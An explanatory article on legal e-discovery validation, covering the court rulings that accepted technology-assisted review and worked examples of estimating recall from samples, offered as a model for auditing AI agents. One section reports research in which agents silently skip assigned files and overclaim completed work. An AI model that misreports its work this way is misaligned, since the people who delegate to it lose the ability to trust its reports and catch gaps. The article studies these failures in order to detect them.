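# Statistical validation in legal e-discovery as a model for checking whether AI agents finished their work

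## Legal discovery, recall and work left undone without notice

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side asks for. When those documents are emails, chat messages and other computer files, lawyers call it electronic discovery, or e-discovery. A large case can involve millions of items, which would cost too much to read in full, and since 2012 US courts have allowed software to do most of the searching. In this process, called technology-assisted review (TAR), software trained or instructed by people decides which documents are relevant or ranks them by relevance.

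Any document search misses some relevant documents. After the review, the side that ran the search can estimate how many it missed by having people judge a random sample of documents afresh. Lawyers call this step validation.

People who delegate work to AI agents have a similar problem. An agent told to check every file in a folder may check only some of them and report back as if it had finished. No published standard appears to apply the legal method to this problem, and it is an open question how much of the method would still work.

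### What the opponent cannot see

Document discovery starts when the requesting party describes in writing the kinds of documents it wants. The producing party then searches its own files and hands over what it finds. Oard and Webber (2013), in their survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, point out that this arrangement is asymmetric, because one side has to write the request without access to the files and the other has to carry it out on its opponent's behalf.

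A responsive document is one that falls within the request. Under the US rules, it must be relevant to what the requesting party asked for but need not be important to the case. Other legal systems require less. In a German lawsuit, a party can demand only documents that it can identify individually. At the time of the survey, England and Wales limited the duty to documents that a party relies on or that help or harm any party's case. With a broader duty, the search has to aim more at finding everything, and it is harder for an outsider to tell whether it did.

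The producing party has good reasons not to solve this problem by letting the requesting party search the files itself. The files include the producing party's communications with its lawyers, which are legally privileged and could reveal its strategy, and a great deal of business and personal material unrelated to the dispute. A party can reclaim a privileged document it released by accident, but Oard and Webber note that an opponent who has read the document may no longer be able to think about the case as before.

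The producing party searches, and the requesting party receives the result, usually with a log of documents that were responsive but privileged. The log does not cover documents that the producing party judged irrelevant or never opened. The producing party also excludes some material earlier, when it decides whose mailboxes to collect and which dates and file types to include. Measurements of completeness typically cover only what remains after those choices.

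The two sides also have opposing interests, because the requesting party hopes to find documents that damage the producing party. A court can punish a party for producing too little or for burying useful documents under useless ones, but the requesting party first needs some reason to think something is missing.

Bad faith is not the only worry, because the searchers may not know what they missed either. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recount an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985. Experienced legal practitioners who knew the documents well believed that their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive ones. The true figure was about 20%. (Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software. That matters little for history and definitions, and more for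 advice on how much checking is enough.)

### Proportionality and the lawyer's signature

Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, determine how thorough a search has to be.

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party may obtain discovery of any non-privileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues at stake, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the relevant information, the importance of the discovery to resolving the issues, and whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. In one Kansas case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 electronic documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

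Proportionality had been in the rules since 1983, but a 2015 amendment moved it back into the definition of what is discoverable, so parties now have no duty to carry out a disproportionate search. In its note on the amendment in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the rules committee acknowledged that some cases involve "information asymmetry", where one party, often an individual plaintiff, has very few documents and the other has vast numbers. The committee thought it proper for the party with more documents to bear the heavier burden. It also recognised that a party pleading excessive expense ordinarily has far better information about that expense than its opponent does, and "perhaps the only information". The requesting party may therefore have to argue about both the cost and the results of a search it cannot observe.

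Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer for the producing party (or the party itself, if it has no lawyer) to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome given the needs of the case. The test is whether the lawyer's investigation, and the conclusions drawn from it, were objectively reasonable in the circumstances. If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

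Under the more widely accepted reading of Rule 26(g), the lawyer's signature does not certify that a document production is complete. *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013) explains that the words "complete and correct" belong to the part of the rule on initial disclosures, the information about witnesses and evidence that each side volunteers at the start of a case. The part on responses to requests leaves them out. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the 2012 decision that first approved TAR, the judge took this view and added that, with more than three million emails to search, no lawyer using any method "could honestly certify" that the production was complete. A few courts have nonetheless applied the phrase to document productions, and Oard and Webber describe the lawyer's duty in the same terms.

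The law thus lets a party leave relevant documents behind if its search was reasonable for the case. Large searches have always missed some, but Schieneman and Gricks observe that TAR made it possible to calculate the shortfall. A lawyer can now sign knowing roughly what share of the relevant documents the other side will never receive, and the parties can then argue about whether that share is acceptable. Ahmadia and colleagues trace many discovery disputes to the parties never agreeing on what "done" meant.

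### From reading everything to ranking and prompting

In linear review, the older method, lawyers read the documents one after another. Reviewers in research exercises between 2006 and 2008 averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take more than 40,000 hours. Keyword searches reduce the number of documents to read, but they can miss relevant ones that do not contain the chosen words.

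TAR comes in three main kinds. In the earliest, TAR 1, people label a training set of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns which features of the text go with each label. People also label a separate control set, which the software does not learn from, and compare the software's predictions with their own labels. They add training documents until the predictions stop improving, and the finished model then classifies or ranks everything else. Continuous learning, or TAR 2, has no separate training stage. The software updates its ranking as reviewers work and commonly puts the documents most likely to be relevant first, so the review can stop when relevant documents have become rare. The newest kind uses a large language model. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as responsive, compares the model's answers on a control set with those of human reviewers who have not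 seen the model's answers, and rewords the prompt until the two agree well enough. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the first commercial products of this kind follow the TAR 1 sequence, with the prompt replacing the training documents.

### Recall, precision and elusion

The same few measures apply to all of these methods and to human reviewers. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. Its prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the collection that is relevant, in this case 10%. A search returns 90 documents, of which 75 are relevant. The other 910 documents are the excluded set, which lawyers often call the null set. The search either set them aside as irrelevant or never examined them.

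| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Excluded set | 25 | 885 | 910 |
| Whole collection | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found, here 75 out of 100, or 75%. It is the measure closest to the requesting party's concern. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant, here 75 out of 90, or 83%. Low precision wastes the reviewers' time and can make useful documents harder to find. The elusion rate is the share of excluded items that are relevant, here 25 out of 910, or 2.7%.

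This search missed a quarter of the relevant documents, though its elusion rate of 2.7% could be misread as a recall of over 97%. Elusion is the share of the excluded set that is relevant, and most of that set is irrelevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Ahmadia and colleagues, who describe confusing the two as a common error, give a more extreme example. In a collection of a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive, a review excludes 900,000 with an elusion rate of 5%. It has missed 45,000 responsive documents, so its recall is only 55%. A low elusion rate can be more misleading when relevant documents are rarer.

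In a real case, nobody has the figures in the table. To learn that the excluded set holds 25 relevant documents, someone would have to read all 910, which is the work the search was meant to avoid. A random sample gives an estimate instead. Suppose a lawyer draws 100 of the 1,000 documents at random and finds 10 relevant ones. The estimated prevalence is then 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points on either side, which gives a range from 4% to 16%. A 95% confidence level means that if the lawyer repeated the draw many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true prevalence.

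The confidence level describes the sampling, not the quality of the search, so a party can be 95% confident that its recall was very low.

### AI agents and silent omissions

An AI agent is a system, generally built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task over many steps, opening files, running commands or using other tools without a person directing each one. Programmers were among the first to delegate long tasks to agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task, do something else, and come back to a report. They rarely follow the individual actions, so the report becomes their main account of what the agent did. Other agents that later pick up the work may also rely on the report.

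A silent omission is assigned work that an agent neither did nor reported as undone. Suppose a company asks an agent to read 40 contracts and list those that renew automatically. The agent opens 31 and returns a list. Its coverage, meaning the share of assigned items that it opened, is 78%. If the agent reports the nine unread contracts, the work is incomplete but the company knows it. If the agent doesn't mention them, the nine contracts are a silent omission. If it says it read all 40, it has also made an overclaim, which is a statement that it did work its own record shows it did not do.

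Researchers define these categories slightly differently. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that agents left at least one assigned file unopened in about two-thirds of runs. They use "omission" only when the agent leaves a gap unmentioned but makes no false claim. Their wider category of "misleading" reports, which also includes explicit overclaims, is the one that corresponds to silent omission. They do not ask whether the agent meant to deceive. The scoring instructions in *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, list "silent omission of part of the core task" among the ways an agent can weaken its work, but make an exception for a shortfall that has a genuine cause and that the agent honestly reports.

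A silent omission is also different from a mistake. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent announced that it had repaired the set-up of a database. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user met the same errors as before. This was a mistake because the agent had attempted the work and got it wrong. A legal elusion rate does not distinguish mistakes from omissions, since a relevant document counts as missed whether a reviewer misjudged it or nobody opened it.

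In both legal discovery and delegation to AI agents, whoever did the work also reports on it, and the failure lies in the part that the recipient does not see. For agents, that part can be large. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how well the same questions about the state of a task could be answered from the agent's accumulated reports and from the full record of its actions. Over 37 tasks, about 93% of the information was recoverable from the record and 52% from the reports. A supervisor who reads only the reports may therefore lack the information needed to notice a problem. The gap does not measure wrongdoing, because a report is a summary and has to leave things out.

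The reason the recipient cannot see the undone work differs between discovery and AI agents. Privilege and the parties' opposing interests keep the requesting party out of its opponent's files. An agent's user can often open both the files and the log of the agent's actions. The main obstacle is time, because checking everything would cancel the benefit of delegating. The log makes one kind of check easy. Smyth and colleagues used it to compute which files an agent had never opened, without anyone having to judge relevance. Their test was lenient, though, because a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count the file as covered, even if the defect the agent should have found was further down.

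## How courts came to accept computer-assisted document review

The federal rules require only a reasonable search, so a party that wanted to use software had to persuade a judge that the software compared well with lawyers reading the documents or running keyword searches, not that it would find everything. By 2011, several experiments had suggested that both of those methods miss many relevant documents. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, relied on the experiments when he approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012).

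### How much lawyers were missing

In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about an accident on the Bay Area Rapid Transit, a Californian rail system, for those answering 51 separate requests. They could keep refining their searches after reading the results, until they believed they had reached 75% recall. Their recall averaged only 20%, but their precision was 79%. Grossman and Cormack, who report these figures in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020), think that searchers often mistake high precision for high recall. Someone whose searches keep returning relevant documents can easily conclude that few remain. In Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly's 2009 laboratory experiment, most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

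Blair and Maron tested searching, rather than reading every document, on a single collection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a broader test, the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), from 2006 to 2011 to compare search methods on legal requests. The organisers scored each method against a gold standard, the best available judgments of which documents were relevant. Keyword searches had an average recall of 57% over 43 topics in 2006, 22% over 50 topics in 2007 and 24% over 45 topics in 2008. Peck wrote that TREC had replicated Blair and Maron's result, which was 20% recall. That fits 2007 and 2008, but the 2006 figure was nearly three times as high, so 20% is not a reliable estimate of keyword recall in general.

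Peck cited a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot of the Electronic Discovery Institute as evidence of how well people review documents. The study used an earlier review in which 225 lawyers had gone through 1.6 million documents, according to Oard and Webber. The researchers compared the original decisions with those of new human reviewers and two computer systems. The new reviewers' recall was only about 46% to 54%, and the two systems did at least as well as they did on every measure. But these measures treated the original lawyers' decisions as correct, including any mistakes. The study could therefore show that the software agreed with those lawyers about as well as the new reviewers did, but not who was right when they differed.

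### The comparison with reading everything

Judges most directly cited a 2011 study by Maura Grossman, then a litigation lawyer in New York, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. They used TREC data to compare two TAR methods with exhaustive manual review. One method, developed by the company H5, applied rules that experts had written to imitate a reviewer's decisions. The other used machine learning from labelled examples. The human reviewers' recall ranged from 25.2% to 79.9% and averaged 59.3%. Grossman and Cormack found the two TAR methods at least as effective as manual review, even though people had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

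Very few parties to a large case read every document, however. They usually ran keyword searches and then read the results, and could miss relevant documents at both stages. In an illustration by Grossman and Cormack, the keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, so overall recall is 49%. If TAR could match exhaustive reading, it would do much better than this usual procedure. The same multiplication applies to TAR when people check the documents the software selects. If the software and the reviewers each achieve 85%, overall recall is 72%, and a keyword search beforehand with the same success rate lowers it to 61%. A recall figure for the software alone can therefore overstate the share of relevant documents that the requesting party will receive.

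The 2011 comparison is weak evidence for TAR in general because it tested two strong methods. Grossman and Cormack later acknowledged that most of the TAR methods at TREC had produced inferior results, and that others had been inconsistent. H5's method was also a trade secret and needed linguists and statisticians to run it. The original paper did warn that not all technology-assisted reviews "are created equal", and Peck quoted the warning in a footnote. But by Grossman and Cormack's account, many vendors relabelled their existing products as TAR and cited the study as evidence that the products worked. The experiment showed that TAR can equal human review, but not that a particular product will do so on a particular collection, so the best response is to test each review on its own documents.

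The gold standard is also questionable, because people decided what was relevant and reviewers often disagree. In another 2011 paper, which Peck also cited, Grossman and Cormack replied that only about 5% of disagreements concern borderline documents and that most of the rest result from human error. If they are right, a more careful review can usually settle which reviewer was correct.

Grossman and Cormack also gained a stake in the field. They trademarked "Continuous Active Learning", the name of the TAR method they recommend. In 2015 Peck appointed Grossman as special master, a court-appointed specialist, to help with TAR issues in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, over Rio Tinto's objection. A small group of people thus produced much of the evidence and the early law. This doesn't undermine the measurements, and Roitblat and his co-authors had separately reached a similar conclusion.

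### Da Silva Moore: approval before any results

Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. Keyword searches would still have left it with a lot to read, since the word "training" alone appeared in 165,208 documents. Both sides accepted TAR in principle but disagreed over how MSL would use it. Peck added a footnote correcting blogs that said he had ordered it.

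MSL first proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck rejected this as a "pig in a poke". He said the cut-off would depend on the statistical results, since low cost alone would not justify a limit that left out many highly relevant documents.

Under the protocol Peck approved, senior lawyers would begin training the software by labelling a random sample of 2,399 documents, along with others they chose by judgment or keyword. Seven more rounds of at least 500 documents each would follow, and Peck could order more if the software's results had not stabilized. MSL would then draw another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had classed as irrelevant, to check that it was not discarding highly relevant ones. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it labelled,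 including the irrelevant ones.

The plaintiffs objected that the protocol did not say how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the review failed. Without a limit, they argued, nobody could tell whether the method worked, and the court was "simply kicking the can down the road". Peck thought the objection premature. He needed to know how many relevant documents MSL would produce, at what cost, and whether the case would grow into a class action before he could judge proportionality. He also wanted to see what kind of documents turned up in the sample, because a single "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several documents that added nothing new might not matter.

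Both positions have merit. Counting documents gives a decisive email the same weight as a routine one, so a fixed limit could lead a court to accept a bad review or reject a good one. But without a limit, the requesting party has to argue about the standard after the other side has paid for its review, when a judge may be reluctant to order that side to start again.

The plaintiffs also invoked Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, which require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. Peck held that these govern evidence at trial. He reasoned that whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, not on how someone found it, so TAR did not have to pass the test that federal courts apply to scientific evidence.

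Peck gave five reasons for his approval: the parties' agreement, the volume of documents, TAR's superiority to manual review and keywords, the need to keep costs proportionate, and the openness of MSL's process. The district court adopted his ruling on April 26, 2012, over the plaintiffs' objections (Falletta, 2012).

### Rio Tinto and Hyles: a choice for the party that searches

Other judges soon let the producing party decide whether to use TAR. In *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), the US tax authority objected to TAR as an "unproven technology". The Tax Court disagreed, saying that the technology industry now widely accepted it. The court added that it would not normally tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should review its paper files, and saw no reason to treat software differently. The tax authority could return to court if it believed the production was incomplete and could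 support that belief.

A year later, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015) that it was "now black letter law", meaning settled law, that a producing party may use TAR if it wants to. The parties had again agreed on a protocol, so he did not have to overrule an objection. He left open whether a party must disclose its training documents, a question on which judges had disagreed. He suggested that a requesting party could check the work in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production and sampling the documents classed as irrelevant.

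Peck also wrote that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review". He reasoned that if using TAR led to expensive arguments in court, parties would avoid it and keep using older methods that attracted less scrutiny.

The Irish High Court decided a more contested case, *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn*, in the same year. It allowed a party to use TAR over the requesting party's objection, and the Irish Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a survey by a US legal research institute, also lists two English rulings from 2016. In *Pyrrho*, both parties asked the court to approve TAR, while in *David Brown v. BCA Trading*, the requesting party opposed it.

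Courts also faced the reverse situation, where the requesting party wanted TAR and the producing party did not. In two earlier US cases, *Kleen Products* and *Biomet*, judges refused to impose it, but by then the producing parties had each spent over $1 million on a search that began with keywords. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck wondered what a court would do if the question came up before the producing party had spent any money.

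Peck had to answer that question himself in *Hyles v. City of New York et al* (2016). The city had not yet started its review and preferred keywords. It objected to the cost of TAR. According to *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016), a summary of the case on an e-discovery law site, the city also doubted that the two sides could work together, given their earlier disputes. Peck agreed with the plaintiff that TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching. He accepted that keywords might produce a less complete result and said he would have liked the city to use TAR, but he refused to order it.

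Peck relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, a set of guidelines that judges often follow, which says that the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The city's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, but the city did not have to use the best tool. Peck wrote that refusing to use technology-assisted review (TAR) might one day be unreasonable, but that it was not yet.

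The Sedona Conference found three decisions up to the end of 2022 that ordered a party to use technology-assisted review because of continuing discovery problems for which that party was at least partly responsible. In the 2020 *Mercedes-Benz* emissions case, a special master let the defendants use keyword searches instead, but warned that he would not look favourably on later complaints about the expense.

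### What moved the judges

The experiments affected the law because Peck cited them to support his view that manual review as the gold standard was a "myth". Opponents of TAR could no longer assume that human reading was the safe alternative. Peck asked what they would suggest instead, and with three million emails to review, there was no good answer.

The experiments were only one reason for the decision in *Da Silva Moore*. Peck called the decision "relatively easy" because the parties had agreed to use TAR, and he had recommended the technology in an article four months earlier. He approved MSL's protocol before anyone had measured how well it worked on MSL's emails, so the promised statistical checks for this case would have to come later. The Sedona Conference likewise concludes that cooperation and agreement weighed heavily in the earliest approvals.

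Two cases from 2014 suggest that judges considered a party's conduct as well as TAR's accuracy. In each, a party had agreed to search with keywords and have people read the results, but later wanted TAR to take over some of the reading. In *Progressive v. Delaney*, the judge accepted that TAR was "far more accurate" than people or keywords but refused the request because Progressive had changed its plan late and without telling anyone, had not yet produced any documents, and would not reveal its training decisions. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, the judge let Bridgestone switch with more than two million documents left to review, and said that he expected full openness.

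A court could also give cost more weight than the statistics. In *Biomet*, the company had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before applying TAR. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again and apply TAR to everything. The judge refused in 2013. He believed that Biomet's process had missed a comparatively modest number of relevant documents, and that it would cost "a million, or millions, of dollars" to test whether starting again would find many more. Grossman and Cormack think he misunderstood the figures. The keywords had a recall of only about 60%, and TAR and human reviewers would each have missed more relevant documents, so the recall of the whole process must have been substantially lower.

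On this evidence, the research made TAR respectable, but agreement, openness and cost usually decided whether a party could use it in a given case. The evidence is selective, however. The Sedona survey covers only disputes that led to judicial decisions, so it leaves out cases in which parties used TAR unchallenged. Peck, who wrote the three best-known opinions, served on the survey's steering committee after he retired.

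Lawyers were slow to adopt technology-assisted review (TAR) even after courts approved it. Four years after *Da Silva Moore*, Grossman and Cormack (2016) called the uptake "remarkably slow" in *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*. They blamed the complicated vocabulary and procedures that had grown up around TAR, including control sets and elusion tests. They were promoting a method that they said needed none of these, but their complaint suggests that if validation becomes too burdensome, lawyers may prefer a worse method that nobody asks them to validate.

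### What "reasonable" came to require

No US statute or rule sets a minimum recall, and no recognised body certifies tools or validation methods; Grossman and Cormack found none when they looked in 2020. Lawyers have therefore had to work out for themselves what a judge would accept. Most of the guidance comes from individual disputes, in which judges have generally looked for a sensible process with quality control and, increasingly, a sample showing what the search missed.

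In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the plaintiffs argued that the city's TAR system was defective. The judge found that people had mislabelled five of 20 documents that the city submitted. She did not think this discredited a system trained on more than 7,000 documents, especially as the city had explained how it trained its reviewers. But she ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a random sample of the documents it had classed as irrelevant. This was sensible because 20 documents are too few to reveal much about the whole review.

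Some judges have held that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) includes validation, and one applied this to keywords in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a dispute over drug prices. The defendants refused to test what their keyword search had missed. The judge noted that sampling the excluded documents was a normal part of TAR and saw no reason to exempt keywords. He ordered a random sample with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points. Peck had said that TAR should not face a higher standard than keywords, and this order required the keyword search to be validated as TAR normally was.

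Courts have not treated validation uniformly. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the judge treated it as an optional feature of the software and held that the requesting party would have to share the cost if it wanted validation. In *Jim Hawk Truck-Trailers*, a 2022 case in South Dakota, the judge decided that further review would be disproportionate, partly because so few of the last 2,000 documents were relevant. That rate was the only review statistic she considered, and it does not directly measure recall.

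Regulators can be more demanding. Since 2021, the Federal Trade Commission's standard request in merger investigations has required companies that use TAR to provide recall, precision and confidence-level statistics or an equivalent. They must also let officials review statistically significant samples of the documents the software classed as irrelevant.

A familiar range of recall figures has nonetheless developed. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the first TAR review reached an estimated recall of 68.5%. The plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%, the company agreed to 80%, and the review had reached 85% when the company stopped. The plaintiff then wanted the company to finish checking another 1,850 documents that might be responsive. The judge refused, finding that 85% was reasonable and within the typical range, and that the plaintiff was in effect demanding 100%. The process had already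 cost $600,000, and only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents were responsive. The judge later ordered the plaintiff to pay 80% of the TAR costs.

A party may have to keep reviewing documents even after recall reaches the usual range. In the *Diisocyanates* antitrust litigation, a special master first rejected the defendants' validation plan in 2021, partly because it would have measured recall only for the TAR stage, ignoring relevant documents that the keywords had already removed. The defendants went ahead with keywords and TAR, and in 2022 reported recall between 74% and 89%. The parties had described 70% to 80% as generally acceptable, and the special master found the figures reasonable. He still told some defendants to continue, because 15% to 19% of the documents in their last batches had been relevant. They had to continue at least until that share fell to 10% and new relevant documents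 no longer added enough to justify the effort.

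## How recall is estimated from random samples

Recall figures such as the 85% in *Lawson* are estimates. Parties can calculate recall in several ways, which can give very different results for the same review.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert ordered one of the more detailed methods for estimating recall in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case against chicken producers. The special master, Maura Grossman, wrote the protocol. Her research had helped technology-assisted review (TAR) gain acceptance.

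A party starts the validation once it reasonably believes it has identified substantially all the responsive documents that are not privileged. It first divides the collection into three groups:

- **Found:** documents that the review identified as responsive, including privileged ones.
- **Rejected:** documents that a human reviewer labelled as not responsive.
- **Unreviewed:** documents that nobody read because the software had excluded them.

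The party draws 500 found documents, 500 rejected documents and 2,000 unreviewed documents at random. It mixes them and removes any sign of which group each came from. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000 without seeing the earlier labels, so that they can't influence the new ones. Human review gets the same kind of test as software. If people reviewed every document, there is no unreviewed group, so the party draws 500 found documents and 2,500 rejected ones.

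To estimate how many responsive documents a group holds, the party multiplies the size of the group by the share of its sample that the lawyer labelled responsive. It then calculates:

estimated recall = responsive documents in the found group ÷ responsive documents in all three groups

Under the order, a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number "shall not be dispositive", whether high or low. The parties must also consider how many documents the review missed, and whether those documents are important or merely repeat what the requesting party already has. The producing party therefore hands over any responsive, non-privileged documents in the sample that it had not already produced, along with a table of all 3,000 labels. If the parties cannot agree that the review is substantially complete, the special master decides. The producing party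 may then have to review more documents and repeat the validation.

In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs wanted a limit set before the review began, while Peck wanted to see what kind of documents the software had missed. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol partly combines these approaches by setting a guide figure at the start and examining the missed documents at the end. But it assumes that the collection is adequate, so, like the defendants' first plan in *Diisocyanates*, it does not account for any responsive documents that keywords have already removed.

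### A worked example

Suppose a party has a million documents. Its review found 100,000, its reviewers rejected another 100,000, and nobody read the other 800,000. The lawyer who labels the samples gets these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
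| Unreviewed | 800,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 525 | 115,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 out of 115,000, or 78%. The review missed about 25,000 responsive documents. The software excluded about 20,000 of them, and reviewers read and rejected the other 5,000. This breakdown helps the party decide whether to read further down the software's ranking or retrain its reviewers.

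The party has to scale up each sample separately before it calculates recall, because each document in the found sample represents 200 documents, while each one in the unreviewed sample represents 400. Combining the samples without scaling and dividing 450 by 525 gives 86%, which is too high because missed documents get too little weight.

### Putting an interval around the estimate

Another random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. To measure how much the estimate varies between samples, let F be the estimated number of responsive documents found and M the estimated number missed. In the example, F is 90,000 and M is 25,000.

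Each estimated count has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw. For a group of N documents and a sample of n, in which a share p is responsive, the standard error is:

N × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 1,342 documents for the found group, 975 for the rejected group and 2,793 for the unreviewed group. M combines the rejected and unreviewed groups, so its standard error is √(975² + 2,793²), or 2,958. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, derives the standard error of recall from those of F and M:

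SE(recall) = √(M² × SE(F)² + F² × SE(M)²) ÷ (F + M)²

The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.0 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 74% to 82%.

The unreviewed group accounts for about 88% of the variance, even though it received two-thirds of the labels. The group is so large that a small error in its rate changes the count of missed documents by thousands. Webber found in his test cases that putting about 80% of the labels outside the found group usually gave an interval close to the narrowest possible. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol puts 83% there.

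This formula assumes that the errors are symmetrical, but that assumption fails when a sample contains very few responsive documents. If the samples of rejected and unreviewed documents contain none, the formula gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. For one team in the 2009 TREC Legal Track, it gave an upper limit on recall of 107%.

Webber recommends a simulation instead. For each group, a computer draws a plausible number of responsive documents, given what the sample contained, and then calculates recall from those numbers. It does this 40,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining results is the interval. The plausible numbers come from a beta-binomial distribution, which in effect adds half a responsive document and half a non-responsive one to each sample, so a sample with no responsive documents does not force the estimate for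 its group to zero.

Webber tested both methods on simulated collections that resembled those in e-discovery. The 95% intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time with the formula and 95% of the time with the simulation. In the worked example, both methods give an interval of about 74% to 82% because the samples contain enough responsive documents. Both methods are approximations, so a party that needs a guaranteed minimum has to use a stricter, one-sided calculation.

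The *Broiler Chicken* order requires only a single estimate of recall, without a confidence interval. This is a weakness, because an estimate of 78% is much less informative if the true recall could easily be 60%.

### Why an elusion test alone misleads

A cheaper method, called an elusion test, is to sample only the unreviewed documents, as MSL planned to do at the end of its review in *Da Silva Moore*. To estimate recall from the result, the party assumes its reviewers correctly labelled everything they read.

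In the worked example, the party would count all 100,000 found documents as responsive and add only the estimated 20,000 responsive documents in the unreviewed group. Its estimated recall would be 100,000 out of 120,000, or 83%, instead of 78%. This estimate is too high both because it includes 10,000 found documents that are not responsive and because it leaves out 5,000 responsive ones that the reviewers rejected. An interval around it would run from about 79% to 87% and still exclude the 78% that the full protocol gives, because the interval accounts for sampling error in the unreviewed group but not for the reviewers' mistakes.

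If the reviewers were careful, the difference may be small. Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery consultant, gives an extreme hypothetical example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by the professional association ACEDS. In his example, 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were responsive. The elusion test gives a recall of 76%, and the *Broiler Chicken* method gives 37%.

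Forrest also cites a 2024 study, by Grossman and four colleagues, of a real review of 169,000 documents. In the five comparisons he reports, the elusion-based estimate was between 16 and 36 points too high. In one of them it was 94%, while the fuller sample gave 65%. Grossman was comparing her own method with a rival one, and Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, whose clients benefit from stricter validation. He also chose cases where the gap was large. But apart from sampling error, an elusion-only estimate can never be too low, so the doubt is only about how much too high it is.

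Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 experiment in which the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one review, a team of 24 people used continuous-learning software. The elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection estimated recall at 64%. The study, quoted in Forrest's ACEDS article, explains that an elusion sample cannot detect responsive documents that reviewers saw and rejected. Judges in the *Uber* case in 2024 and the *Insulin Pricing* case in 2025 had already rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone, and ordered samples from all three groups.

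An elusion rate is even less informative without a recall calculation. Suppose the excluded set has 800,000 documents and an elusion rate of 3%, so the review missed 24,000 responsive documents. Its recall is 81% if it found 100,000 responsive documents, but only 29% if it found 10,000. Both reviews would satisfy a fixed ceiling on elusion like the 3% in *James v. Cerebras*.

The uncertainty in an elusion rate also matters more when a review found few responsive documents. Lilith Bat-Leah of the e-discovery company Epiq shows this in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. In her example, a sample of 383 from 100,000 unreviewed documents contains five responsive ones, so the review probably missed between 400 and 3,000. Its recall would then be between 91% and 99% if it found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if it found 4,000.

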